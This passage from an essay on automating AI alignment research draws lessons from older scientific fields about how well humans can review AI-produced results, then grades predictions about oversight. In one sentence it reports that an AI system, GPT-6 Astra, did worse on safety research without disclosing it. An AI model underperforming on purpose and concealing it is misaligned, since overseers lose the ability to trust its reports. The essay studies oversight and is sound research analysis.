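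The older fields give this hope mixed support. Scientists did identify the false drug hits and the disordered crystals, but this took between two months and several years, and in the A-Lab's case the critics came from outside the project. Another reason for doubt, from Lermen, is that agents may speed up research on AI capabilities more than alignment research, because capabilities research usually has clearer scores.

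AI can also help explain results, as it did with the Riemann proof and enterololin. But biologists could test enterololin's suggested mechanism in the laboratory. An AI-written explanation of why a system is safe is much less useful unless it also predicts something that people can check.

Carlsmith points out that people usually also have evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research without disclosing it.

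*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, raises a different objection. It challenges the idea that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters have inferred from this idea that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends mainly on institutional capacity rather than intelligence.

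The older fields support that view. Astronomers still lack enough telescope time for spectra, despite better software, and funding habits and career risks have kept biologists away from neglected genes. The rapid check of the Riemann proof relied on a library and several checkers that people had spent years building. A developer that waits until the critical period to organize independent review will probably be too late.

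### Predictions

A prediction counts as strong here if both the older fields and recent experience with AI agents support it, moderate if the support comes mainly from the older fields, and weak if it rests mostly on argument.

People will examine a shrinking share of AI-produced alignment results in detail, even if they examine more of them in total. The evidence is strong. This happened with code review at the company He and colleagues studied, and astronomers expect it to happen with Rubin's supernovae. The prediction would fail if computing costs kept the agents' output low, or if developers held results back until someone had reviewed them.

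There is also strong evidence that a different kind of test will expose errors that more tests of the same kind would miss. This was true of false drug hits, KataGo and the agents' work on prompt injection. An overseer with a fixed budget should spend part of it on tests that share neither a method nor a model with the original work.

Alignment researchers will probably concentrate on failures that already have good benchmarks and neglect those that are hard to measure. The evidence for this prediction is moderate. Scientists have used AI most where data is plentiful, and biologists still favour genes that were easy to study decades ago. But AlphaFold shifted basic research toward less-studied areas, so inexpensive new benchmarks for neglected failures might draw alignment researchers to them.

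A few important results will get good explanations within months, and most of the others will never get one. This prediction has moderate support from mathematics, where the Riemann proof drew far more expert attention than OpenAI's October results. The missing explanations matter less if agents keep reusing familiar techniques, because one explanation can then cover hundreds of methods. Overseers would do well to start with the methods that fit no known family.

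Corrections to safety claims will often arrive after the developer has released the system. Errors in the A-Lab paper and in gene databases took a long time to correct, and AI companies release new models several times a year. The evidence for this prediction is only moderate, because people in formal mathematics can check a result within a day if they have prepared for it.

The most serious prediction, which also has the weakest support, is that a developer may release a dangerous system because many studies, most of them sound, share a false assumption. The reasoning is valid, but none of the six older fields had to combine so much evidence into one decision that people might be unable to reverse, so their records are of little use in estimating how likely this is. Researchers could start to find out by planting known flaws in a large body of AI-written research and counting how many the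 reviewers catch. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise of this kind. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes an earlier proposal for a blind test of safety researchers, which its author now thinks mostly does not work in its current form.
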